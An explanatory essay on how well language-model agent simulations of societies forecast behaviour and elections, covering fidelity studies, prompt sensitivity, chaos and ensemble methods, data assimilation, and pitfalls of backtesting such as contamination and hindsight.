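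In their revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt their agents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The new agents matched 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more survey answers than the GPT-4o agents, but were less lifelike in two other ways. The interview-based agents' answers had 84% of the spread found among real participants, compared with 93% for GPT-4o. The new agents also exaggerated the effects of experiments more, by a median factor of 5.2 instead of 3.3. The prompts had changed too, so the model may not be responsible for all of the difference.

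### Errors in the average

In the Columbia study, errors about individuals often didn't cancel out across the group, which could be a problem for forecasting elections. The twins' average answer differed from the humans' by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten real people would give an equally good estimate of the average.

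The twins' answers also had a narrower spread than their humans' answers on 154 outcomes. A simulated electorate with this flaw could have too few stubborn supporters on either side and too many voters near the middle, who are easily swayed.

Old polls are hard to beat at predicting how people will answer the same questions. Park and colleagues compared the answers of their best agents and the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey with those of real participants. To match the participants' answers, about 11% of the agents' answers would have to move to another option, compared with 7% of the survey's.

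*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model that starts from existing polls and simulates only how each group departs from the national result. Imam, whose company sells the model, trained it on more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 countries. On familiar opinion surveys, it got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model. But on surveys conducted after the underlying language model's release, most of which repeated old questions, it was less accurate than assuming that each group's difference from the national figure hadn't changed since the previous survey. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had about 30% less error than Imam's model.

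### A voting experiment with 20,000 agents

During the 2010 American midterm elections, researchers ran an experiment on 61 million Facebook users. Some saw a reminder to vote, and others saw the same reminder with the faces of friends who had already voted. The version with friends was much more effective and brought 340,000 people to the polls.

Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford repeated the experiment with 20,000 agents (Kwok, 2025, *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*). They took the agents' ages, jobs and other details from census data, used a language model to fill in political views and voting habits, and placed the agents at random on a real Twitter network. Over 30 rounds, each representing a day before the election, the agents could post, follow one another and change their minds about voting.

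The message about friends raised turnout by 3.9% among agents who saw it, while the plain reminder made little difference. The message about friends also worked better than the reminder on real people, but it raised their turnout by only about 0.4%. The indirect effect, on agents who saw only their friends' related posts, was much smaller than the real one.

Shirani suggests that the agents gave each message their full attention, while a real user might see the reminder, then a post about a football match, and forget to vote. The indirect effect may have been too weak because real friends and spouses matter more to each other than connected agents do. Placing the agents at random may have weakened it further, since real friends tend to have a lot in common.

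Getting the order right is useful, but it is fairly weak evidence here because the Facebook experiment is famous and the language model was probably trained on accounts of it. The Columbia twins also did better on well-known experiments. Alder's campaign could have used the simulation to pick the better of the two reminders, but the tenfold error would also have made it seem that a reminder could rescue a candidate who was well behind. Comparing a reminder with sending no message wouldn't cancel the error, because the error comes from how the agents respond to the message.

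Simulated agents exaggerate some effects much more than others, so a forecaster can't correct every effect by dividing it by the same number. Park and colleagues had their original interview-based agents take part in five psychology experiments alongside the real participants. The agents exaggerated one effect by a factor of about 1.3 and another by a factor of 9. About a third of the exaggeration arose because the researchers measured each effect relative to the spread of answers, which was narrow for the agents.

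Imam's model also seemed to overreact when it had no outside estimate to work from. It predicted that 45% of affected riders would change their behaviour during a planned metro closure, almost regardless of the delay. A standard transport formula gave 9.3%, and the model gave 11.8% when it started from the formula's answer. The closure hasn't happened, so nobody knows which figure is closest.

### Agreeable agents and tidy opinions

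Smallville's agents rarely said no, and later agents are still too nice in some ways. The Columbia twins were more likely than the people they simulated to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They matched those people least well on questions where one answer was clearly more socially acceptable, and less well than average on politics. DAPLab, a Columbia laboratory involved in the study, reports that richer descriptions of people pushed the results in a progressive direction. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in their revised agents, so the lean may depend on the model or the questions.

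Simulated people's opinions are also more strongly correlated than real people's. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic facts, the average correlation between answers to different questions was 0.36, three times the 0.12 among real participants. Unlike many real conservatives, a simulated one would hold the conservative view on nearly everything. News that changed one such agent's opinion would probably change many others' in the same direction, which could look like herding even if the agents never talked to one another.

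True herding, in which agents copy one another more than people do, is harder to establish. In their analysis of public mood, Zhang and colleagues showed how a simulated majority can keep growing, but they didn't measure how readily real people conform. Ziems and colleagues note that researchers typically assess interacting agents by asking human judges how lifelike they seem. Such ratings can't show whether the agents conform more than people do.

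### A week in an office

Agents in long simulations may also stop behaving like the people they started as. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a shared office for a working week with 11 cameras and labelled what everyone was doing, such as using a computer, talking or eating. They then used six methods to simulate an eight-hour day for the five people they had recorded most.

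Giving the agents statistics about real routines brought the overall mix of activities closest to reality. But it also split the day into too many short activities and made each person's days too similar to one another. A simulation can get the totals right and still be wrong about individuals. For example, if one worker talks for four hours and another for none, a simulation in which both talk for two hours has the correct total.

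Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which simulations of people's long-term online activity converged on a rather positive "average person". Li and Tao expect agents to drift out of character because each agent's description is fixed text, which may keep it consistent for a short conversation but not a long one. They infer this from how such agents work and don't measure it. M²Sim's much larger errors over whole online discussions show that long simulations can go wrong, but not how much of the error comes from drift.

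### Plausible agents in an incomplete world

Li and Tao argue more broadly that simulated societies can mislead even when every agent sounds convincing. Many different ways of making decisions can produce the same believable sentence. An agent that says "I'm voting for Birch because of rents" might care about rents, or might be repeating what people of its age and income usually say. These two kinds of agent would behave differently if rents fell, but the transcript wouldn't show which kind the modeller had. Training on people's stories might improve how an agent explains its motives without making it act on them.

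Their second objection is that conversation is only part of a society. A government can reduce tax evasion by auditing more people, and a website can change what users choose by changing the default option. A simulation in which agents only talk to one another has no audits or defaults to change. The modeller may instead tell the agents that audits are now more common, and the result then depends on how the model interprets that sentence.

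Li and Tao argue for building better surroundings for the agents, and don't claim that agents are useless. Farmer's housing model already has the kind of surroundings they want, including simulated banks and lending rules, though its agents are much simpler.

### Paragraphs, bullet points and tables

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on details that modellers rarely report. In their first simulation, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

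All the agents had the same personality, strategic and keen to maximise their own points. The researchers described this personality in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, pairs of agents described in a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs described in a paragraph. The gap was about 77 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

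Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative too. Changing how the record of earlier rounds was written had a much smaller effect, usually changing cooperation by less than 10 points.

In the second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions discussed the regulation of AI on a social network for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the interaction was between agents on the same side:

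| Setting changed | Interaction within the same side |
|---|---|
| Connected agents more alike at the start | from 46% to 54% |
| Ten posts in each feed instead of five | from 54% to 57% |
| Best-connected places held by supporters of regulation instead of opponents | from 69% to 76% |
| How often agents were active, or how far back they remembered | no significant change |

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because real discussions also depend on who is connected to whom. A forecaster should therefore find out what the real network looks like. But nothing in a voter's life corresponds to bullet points in a prompt, so a forecast that depends on them is unreliable. As with the choice of network in Light Society, repeated runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all use the same prompt.

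Ye and colleagues argue that simulation with language models needs its own checks for sensitivity to settings. To the objection that every research method has this sensitivity, they reply that other fields have standard checks for it. They also say the checks should match the claim, in response to the objection that testing every setting would cost too much. Someone looking for ideas needs only a few checks, far fewer than someone advising a government.

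### Predicting who will take part

All of these tests had the advantage of starting with a known list of participants. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* presents OpenSim, a system that simulates discussions on Chinese social media without such a list. At each step, OpenSim forecasts the number of posts, draws that many users from a pool and writes their posts.

OpenSim's error was on average 35% lower than that of MF-LLM, the earlier system that tracks a written summary of the public mood, even though MF-LLM received the real list of who posted at each step. However, OpenSim drew its participants from the records of the same discussion, so everyone in its pool had taken part. When OpenSim used 15,992 profiles from elsewhere, the two systems did about equally well. That is still a respectable result for OpenSim, because only MF-LLM had the list of who posted.

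Another test measured how much advance knowledge helps. It used KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match, and averaged the results over three language models.

| What the system knew in advance | Error |
|---|---|
| Neither future participants nor outside announcements | 1.33 |
| Outside announcements | 1.10 |
| Outside announcements and future participants | 0.71 |

A forecaster has neither kind of information, and having both removes almost half of the error. M²Sim did well on long discussions partly because it was one of the systems given the real participants. A campaign simulation tested in the same way would start with the information that the person with the damaging video was going to appear.

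### Faults that better data has reduced

In a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can fix the known faults, particularly by giving models richer information about people and training them on social-science data. They recommend using simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, which are much more modest uses than forecasting an election and still let researchers check the results with real people.

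In their revision, Park and colleagues found support for part of this defence. They compared Claude Opus 5.5 agents given only demographic facts with agents given both an interview and survey answers, always leaving out the question the agents had to predict.

| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
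| Correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Lean towards the most profitable choice in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Across eight such measures, the richer information closed a median of 54% of the gap between the simulation and real people. It also made the agents more individual. In a sample of 200 participants, agents agreed with the person they simulated 73% of the time and with a generic agent 64% of the time. The Columbia twins, by contrast, were closer to the generic model than to the people they simulated. The tests differed, though. Park and colleagues predicted some survey answers from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, as a forecaster usually must.

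Park and colleagues narrowed the gap further by fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' interviews and answers. The fine-tuned model closed a median of 69% of it. Three of the researchers went on to found the company Simile, but they also report failures. Neither method made the agents' choices in the economic games more humanlike overall. The prompted agents leaned too far towards maximising their earnings, and the fine-tuned model gave away too much. Park and colleagues suggest supplementing what people say about themselves with records of what they do, such as their everyday computer use.

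## How fast errors grow and what many runs can recover

Even if simulated voters behaved exactly like real ones, the simulation would start with some facts about them slightly wrong. In chaotic systems, small errors like these grow until they ruin the forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation and entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Language models may add chaos of their own, which Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) try to quantify in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*.

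In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly like a debt with compound interest. The time before a forecast becomes useless is:

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ starting error)

Here λ is the growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. If errors double every five days, λ is ln(2) ÷ 5, or about 0.139 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately then extends the forecast by ln(1,000) ÷ 0.139, or about 50 days. Extending it another 50 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

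The formula doesn't include computing speed. A faster computer finishes each run sooner and leaves time for more runs, but it doesn't make the starting state more accurate.

The value of better measurement depends on how fast errors grow. If they double every hour, the thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only about ten hours. Nobody has established a doubling time for election campaigns, and different parts of a campaign may have different ones. A rumour's audience can double in an hour, while party loyalties barely change in a year. Some errors shrink. If Alder's driver takes a wrong turn on the way to the debate, the driver turns round and Alder still arrives on time.

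### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later research raised this estimate only slightly. One study found that reducing current errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

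That gain is smaller than the formula predicts. With a five-day doubling time, a tenfold improvement should add nearly 17 days to the range forecasters already have. The formula overestimates the gain because λ isn't constant. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in the position of a large storm system. Once forecasters remove the large errors, the small ones quickly grow to replace them. Something similar could happen in a society, where gossip spreads faster than public opinion changes.

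Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a weather model trained on past weather. They ran it from a recorded starting state, compared the result with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. After many rounds of adjustment, the error at ten days was 86% lower on average, and the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days. But no forecaster could have made these adjustments, because they depended on knowing the later weather. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When a different model, Pangu-Weather, started from the same adjusted states, its error fell by at most 21%.

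A modeller could probably do the same with a past election, making a poor simulation reproduce the result if they had enough freedom to adjust unrecorded facts, such as how strongly each voter felt. The match would be weak evidence that the simulation could predict the next election.

Weather services have used ensembles of forecast runs since the early 1990s. Forecasters can be fairly confident when the runs stay close together, but not when they spread out. Vonich and Hakim cite research in which ensembles extended forecasting skill to about 23 days, because averaging the runs removes random errors.

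Once the runs have spread out completely, a single run is a worse forecast than the average. Suppose Alder's vote share varies around 52% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, both in the simulation and in reality. The typical error is then:

Ensemble average: 3 points

Single run: √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The single run has a larger error because its own accidents add to those of the real campaign. But its story is more vivid, so a campaign might trust it more.

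An ensemble can show only the uncertainty that the modeller puts into it, as with Light Society's nearly identical runs.

### Correcting a run with new observations

Weather forecasters also correct their simulations as new measurements arrive, a process called data assimilation. They run the model forward for a few hours, compare it with readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites, move the simulated weather towards those readings, and continue. A simple version of the correction is:

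corrected value = simulated value + *K* × (observed value − simulated value)

*K* = (simulation's error)² ÷ [(simulation's error)² + (observation's error)²]

Suppose a simulation gives Alder 55% of the vote, with a typical error of 4 points, and a new poll gives Alder 50%, with a typical error of 2 points. *K* is 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8, so the corrected figure is 51%, which is closer to the poll because the poll is more accurate.

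Polls, market prices, sales figures and social-media posts could provide data about a society, as weather stations do about the atmosphere. They are poorer instruments, though, partly because people choose whether to take part. Many voters refuse to talk to pollsters, and the people who post about politics aren't typical voters.

The larger difficulty is that a poll corrects only a total. To bring Alder down from 55% to 51%, the modeller has to make four in every hundred simulated voters change sides, and the poll doesn't show which ones. If the voters are language-model agents, those who were changed may still have many reasons to vote for Alder in their memories, and they may soon switch back.

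*Data assimilation with agent-based models using Markov chain sampling* (2022) reports that researchers had made relatively little progress in combining the two techniques. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) calls examples of the combination extremely rare. One obstacle is that meteorologists designed data assimilation methods for quantities such as temperature, which can change by a small amount, while a voter's choice between Alder and Birch can't.

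Researchers have found some ways around this, mostly for epidemics and other simple cases. *Data Assimilation for Robust UQ Within Agent-Based Simulation on HPC Systems* (2025) uses observations to correct a simple model of an epidemic's totals, then passes the corrected estimates to a simulation of individual people. The Markov chain method generates many detailed histories that fit the observed totals, and has been demonstrated on simulated predators and prey.

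A third method, the particle filter, starts with many runs, discards those that don't match the latest observations and copies the rest. It can discard too many runs. If only ten of 1,000 simulated campaigns match this week's polls, the next ensemble consists of copies of those ten, and a campaign that would have matched the final result may already be gone. The policy-diffusion paper describes a crowd simulation in which this happened.

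A correction may also improve a forecast while fixing the wrong thing. A later study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting weather and improved forecasts by about as much, so the improvement alone didn't show whether the model or the starting weather had been at fault. If a simulation overestimates Alder's support in September, the modeller can make voters like Alder less at the start or make them react more strongly to bad news. Either change might make the simulation match September's polls, but the two could give very different forecasts for November.

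Vonich and Hakim partly solved this problem by changing the starting state only when the change improved forecasts by both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. Someone simulating a society could try the same with two different language models, although models trained on similar text may share faults.

### What nobody records

No instrument measures what voters privately believe or records a chance meeting on a train that changed someone's mind. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results came out in 2020, gives some idea of how much such gaps in the data matter. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including eviction and job loss, for families in a long-running American study.

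The teams predicted several outcomes, including a child's school grades at 15. For grades, they had 12,942 pieces of information from birth to age nine, and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best prediction scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average grade for every child and 1 is perfect. Because the scale uses squared errors, a score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would be if every prediction were the average.

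To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error arises because children with identical recorded information can still have different results. Learning error comes from misjudging the average result for such children, and it is the only one of the two that a better model can reduce.

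The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed, both after the period covered by the data. Charles's grades were expected to average 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75 because he took his online classes that term in the basement, where he often played video games. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small. The survey didn't ask about neighbours, though it could have.

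Recording more facts would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information were a yes-or-no answer, the possible combinations would far outnumber the people who have ever lived. Language models may help because they already have background knowledge. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that they predicted these outcomes from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 at least about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did. The Challenge's low score is therefore not a permanent limit, although nothing Bella wrote at nine could have revealed that her father was about to die.

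### The bouncing ball

In the LessWrong discussion of *Dreams of AIXI*, Cannell pointed out that people could already simulate the weather about a week ahead, using computers that would look simple in the future. A critic replied that accurate predictions get exponentially harder the further ahead they go. The critic added that society is much more chaotic than the weather, and that the weather is only one of the things that disturb society.

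Cannell asked why this exponential relationship should hold for every possible method of simulation. He also used his idea of scale separation to argue that society depends largely on what happens in people's brains, which a simulation can copy accurately at the right level of detail. He considered turbulent air "chaotic all the way down", with no level at which a simulation could do the same.

The critic then described a child throwing a bouncy ball. Mass, elasticity and wind resistance are enough to predict the first couple of bounces. Predicting a couple more requires detailed information about turbulence in the air. Somewhere in the teens, according to an article the critic remembered but couldn't find, the gravity of particles across the observable universe starts to matter. The ball bounces into the street, the child runs after it, and a car hits the child. This changes the lives of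 everyone the child would have met, and of everyone those people would have met. The critic expected many such events every minute.

The LessWrong post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* says that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. At that rate, an error the width of an atom exceeds a centimetre after 12 collisions.

Cannell suggested that a roll of the dice in Las Vegas would be a better example, but said neither example proved the exponential relationship in general. He also thought the argument was beside the point, because many important questions are about probabilities. For example, a simulator could estimate how likely intelligent life was to evolve on Earth by running many histories and counting how often it did. In early simulations, the simulator could discard runs that strayed from known history.

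The critic admitted having no formal proof but thought the evidence clearly favoured chaos. The critic also pointed out that a simulation meant to give probabilities needs far less detail. Programs that predict how forests develop can leave out some mechanisms with almost no effect on the results, although leaving out others changes the results completely. Simulating a forest's animals in enough detail to make them conscious would take an enormous amount of computing without improving accuracy.

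The critic is right about detailed histories. Cannell's level of detail could at best protect a simulation from random noise inside people's heads, but people also react to what happens around them. Even a perfect copy of the driver's brain would lead to the wrong prediction if the simulated ball rolled into a different street.

Some outcomes may still be predictable even if the accident with the ball isn't. The accident is a disaster for one family. Unless the child was Alder's, though, it would probably barely change Alder's vote share three weeks later. It also doesn't affect how many children are likely to be hit by cars this year. Cannell is right that many runs can estimate such probabilities, but the critic's forest weakens Cannell's case for simulating complete minds to do so.

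It is uncertain whether brains have the level of detail Cannell needs. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by a group that researches the future of AI, found evidence of both chaotic and orderly behaviour at nearly every scale, from single nerve cells to societies. During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the brain's electrical activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a thousandfold better measurement would extend a forecast by only three to five seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic. Even if it is, someone whose behaviour is unpredictable from one second to the next can still vote for the same party all their life.

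### Eight versions of the same music market

Real history happens only once, so nobody can check how differently it might have gone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this in their Music Lab experiments by creating several histories with real people (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 unknown songs to listen to, rate and download.

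Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Their downloads gave the researchers a measure of each song's quality. The software randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The same song could be a hit in one world and do poorly in another. In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than among participants who couldn't see the download counts. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more noticeable. Success then became more unequal and harder to predict.

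Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent to the process, and that knowing more about the songs or participants wouldn't remove it. Their conclusion is convincing for forecasters who know only what the population is like. It doesn't rule out the optimists' perfect simulator, because the worlds contained different people who arrived in different orders. A simulator that knew every person's mind and exact arrival time might predict each world's winner, but no real forecaster has that information.

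The eight worlds are effectively an ensemble of runs with people instead of software. Comparing them showed how unequal success would be and roughly how much quality protected a song from doing badly, but not which of the better songs would win.

A sequel, *Leading the Herd Astray*, recruited another 12,207 participants and showed some of them false download counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. An error in a simulated society's starting state could also last if its agents copied one another as the participants did.

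### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Long-range forecasts are easier for things that change slowly. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported how accurately experts had forecast, in 1988 and 1997, which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. The forecasts were for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined faster on borders.

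One possible explanation is that a nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can recognise, while a border can change after a sudden political collapse. Forecasters had a good chance of being right on both subjects, because most countries neither start a nuclear programme nor see their borders change. Tetlock's results are therefore weak evidence about detailed forecasts of a whole society over 25 years, where new discoveries would also matter, as Popper argued.

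### A papal election that students keep rerunning

Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, has her students act out the papal election of 1492. As she describes in *Inventing the Renaissance*, about sixty students play cardinals, monarchs and minor officials for three weeks. Each receives more than twenty pages about their character's goals, allies, enemies and resources, which can include armies, holy relics and marriageable nieces. The students write letters, make deals and betray one another.

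Palmer has run the election many times. The same powerful cardinals are always the leading candidates, and one of them usually wins, but always narrowly. An outsider backed by an unexpected coalition usually competes too. A war follows every time, but the sides change. France may invade Spain one year and join it against the Holy Roman Empire the next. In one run, a network of marriages seemed about to unite Europe's four great crowns in permanent peace, until someone assassinated a crown prince.

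Palmer's class once met a class studying Machiavelli's political thought, and she asked what Machiavelli would have expected if Milan had become a republic. The other class said the republic would be unstable, because its people had no republican tradition and ambitious families would try to seize power. Palmer's students said it would depend on one cardinal's standing with the pope, a feud between two Roman families and whether the emperor was busy with Hungary. An ensemble can support a general answer like the other class's, but a specific one like her students' requires a starting state as detailed as their character sheets, and the runs differ even with that detail.

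The repeated wars are limited evidence about the real 1492 because Palmer wrote the characters' goals and may have made war likely from the start. She also moved some figures in time to stop students from copying history. The number of runs is small too. If the chance of war were 75%, all ten runs would still end in war about 6% of the time. Software could run the election thousands of times, but any bias in the character sheets would affect every run.

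Palmer also says that students who worked hard usually prevented much of the damage, even though nobody could predict or control the outcome. This is encouraging for what-if simulation, which only has to show whether an action helps on average.

### Rates, ranges and names

Running a simulation many times can show how often something happens, how widely the results vary and which patterns recur, but usually not who will do it or when. Suppose one of Alder's 40 advisers resigns in 600 of 1,000 simulated 21-day campaigns. If the simulator is accurate, the campaign can plan for a 60% chance of a resignation. But if all 840 combinations of adviser and day (40 × 21) are about equally likely, the chance that a given adviser resigns on a given day is about 0.07%. A million runs would estimate that chance more precisely but wouldn't increase it.

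The Fragile Families data have the same pattern. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. That rate is a useful starting point for estimating how many similar families will be evicted, but it doesn't identify which ones.

Some names and dates are still predictable. The election date is already set, and if Alder is 20 points ahead, small accidents probably won't stop Alder from winning. An ensemble can't recover the names and dates that depend on many small accidents, such as which adviser loses their temper on which day.

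Totals can also be hard to predict. The climate scientists Annan and Connolley (2005) explain in *Chaos and Climate* that chaos matters greatly for weather forecasts but apparently much less for the climate. The Earth's tilt determines the seasons, so a forecaster can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on July 12th. Societies have fewer such fixed causes. In Music Lab, a few early downloads could grow into a large share of the market, and in a close election a storm in one city could decide who governs. If Alder and Birch each win half the runs, the campaign still won't know who will win, but the ensemble may have recovered everything that can be known in advance.

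## How simulated forecasts are tested and how they have scored

Even odds for Alder and Birch may be the best forecast anyone can make, or the simulator may be no better than a coin toss. To find out which, the campaign would need the simulator's record on many other events. Weather forecasters build such a record quickly because they get a new result every day. People who simulate societies have far fewer results, and most of those are already in the training data of the language models behind their agents.

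### Different causes with the same result

Most modellers first check whether a simulation reproduces something that has already happened. Schelling's chessboard model passes this check because its two colours separate into blocks, as racial groups have in many American cities. But Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that the model leaves out leading explanations of segregation, such as structural racism and redlining, in which banks refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods.

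A simulated city could become segregated because residents prefer neighbours like themselves or because banks discriminate in lending, and the map could look the same either way. A law against discriminatory lending would change the city only in the second case, so a modeller who has checked only the map can't predict the law's effect.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted, and recorded how the researchers had checked their results. In 22 of the studies the main check was subjective, and 15 had no other kind. Someone judged whether the agents were believable, or the researchers noted a resemblance to a familiar pattern such as an echo chamber. Some studies used a language model as the judge, which is circular. (One person did all the classifying, so the counts may be slightly off.)

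Reproducing a familiar pattern is especially weak evidence when the agents run on language models, because the models' training data may have described the pattern. In one of the studies, for example, fake political news spread faster than other fake news, as earlier research had found.

Objective checks can also measure the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a website's ranking system changes what people share, knowing that the agents write like real users doesn't help much. A more relevant check in the review gave simulated shoppers part of a real person's Amazon history and compared their next choices with the rest of that history. Alder's campaign would similarly want to know whether simulated voters change their minds when real ones do.

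The review covers studies found by March 2025. In October 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* still described the methods for validating such simulations as being at an early stage.

### How the answer gets into a backtest

In a backtest, a method forecasts past events using only what people knew beforehand. The forecasts can be scored immediately, but language models can easily spoil the test. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The model may have read about the outcome in its training data, which is called contamination, or it may find a later article when it searches for evidence. A model asked today to forecast the 2022 World Cup will name Argentina, the winner, with near certainty.

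A clean backtest also doesn't stay clean, because next year's models will be trained on data that covers events after this year's models finished training. Telling a model to ignore those events doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites research in which models told to ignore later events failed to behave like models that had never read about them.

HINDCAST prevents searches from leaking later information by using a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments and showing the model only those written before a chosen date. HINDCAST tested nine models on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all about events that happened after the models were released. Each forecast was made as of the day before the market closed. Reading the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179.

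However, an automated check that used the known outcomes had kept only questions for which Reddit already contained strong evidence. Reading Reddit would probably help less on questions chosen without hindsight.

### An election replayed with hindsight

The modeller's knowledge of the outcome can also influence a forecast, even if the language model doesn't know the outcome. *FLOCK VOTE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election in seven swing states, with 1,000 agents in each. The agents' age, race, religion, education and other details followed official statistics. Each agent read short summaries of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, then gave a probability of voting for Trump, for Harris, or for neither. The agents never spoke to one another, so this was more like a simulated poll than a simulated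 world.

In the simulation, Trump won six of the seven states and Harris won Nevada by 0.17 percentage points. In the actual election, Trump won all seven. The main model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max from April 2024, so it couldn't have memorised the November result. The forecast depended heavily on which model the researchers used. The table shows average support in Georgia, as a percentage, when each model received the same neutral information.

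| Model | Trump | Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | 49.6 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 42.5 | 40.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | 35.3 | 51.4 |

Four of the six models predicted the wrong winner in Georgia, including a newer version of the model that predicted the right one. Zhou and colleagues chose a Chinese model to avoid the political leanings of American ones, and they call their choice of version "fortuitous". A team forecasting in October 2024 couldn't have known which version to trust.

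The forecasts also depended on wording. Across eight neutral versions of the background information, Harris's support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%. The order of the names on the answer form also changed some votes. With Trump listed first, one agent, a woman over 75, answered 0.3 for Trump, 0.5 for Harris and 0.2 for neither. With Harris listed first, the agent gave the same three numbers in the same order, which put Harris at 0.3 and Trump at 0.5.

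A modeller who already knows the result and can choose among models and wordings may, without meaning to cheat, settle on a combination that reproduces it. Zhou and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the checks that reveal this problem. Modellers can avoid this by fixing every choice in advance and publishing the forecast before the vote.

Six out of seven is also less impressive than it sounds. Trump won all seven states, so they are closer to one independent result than to seven. Someone who flipped a single coin to pick the winner of all seven would have had an even chance of getting every state right.

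### How many questions a test needs

A tester who wants to know whether a simulation forecasts better than some rival can give both the same questions. For each question, the tester subtracts one squared error from the other, then averages the differences. Suppose the simulation's Brier score is really 0.02 better, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The number of independent questions needed is:

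(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting an improvement of only 0.01 would require four times as many questions, or about 3,100.

The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, but published results suggest it is about right. Li and colleagues compared two versions of Claude Opus on about 1,500 questions and found a difference of 0.009, which could be statistically significant only if the standard deviation was at most about 0.18. Forecasts from a simulation and a direct forecaster would probably differ more than those from two versions of the same model, so comparing them might take more than 780 questions.

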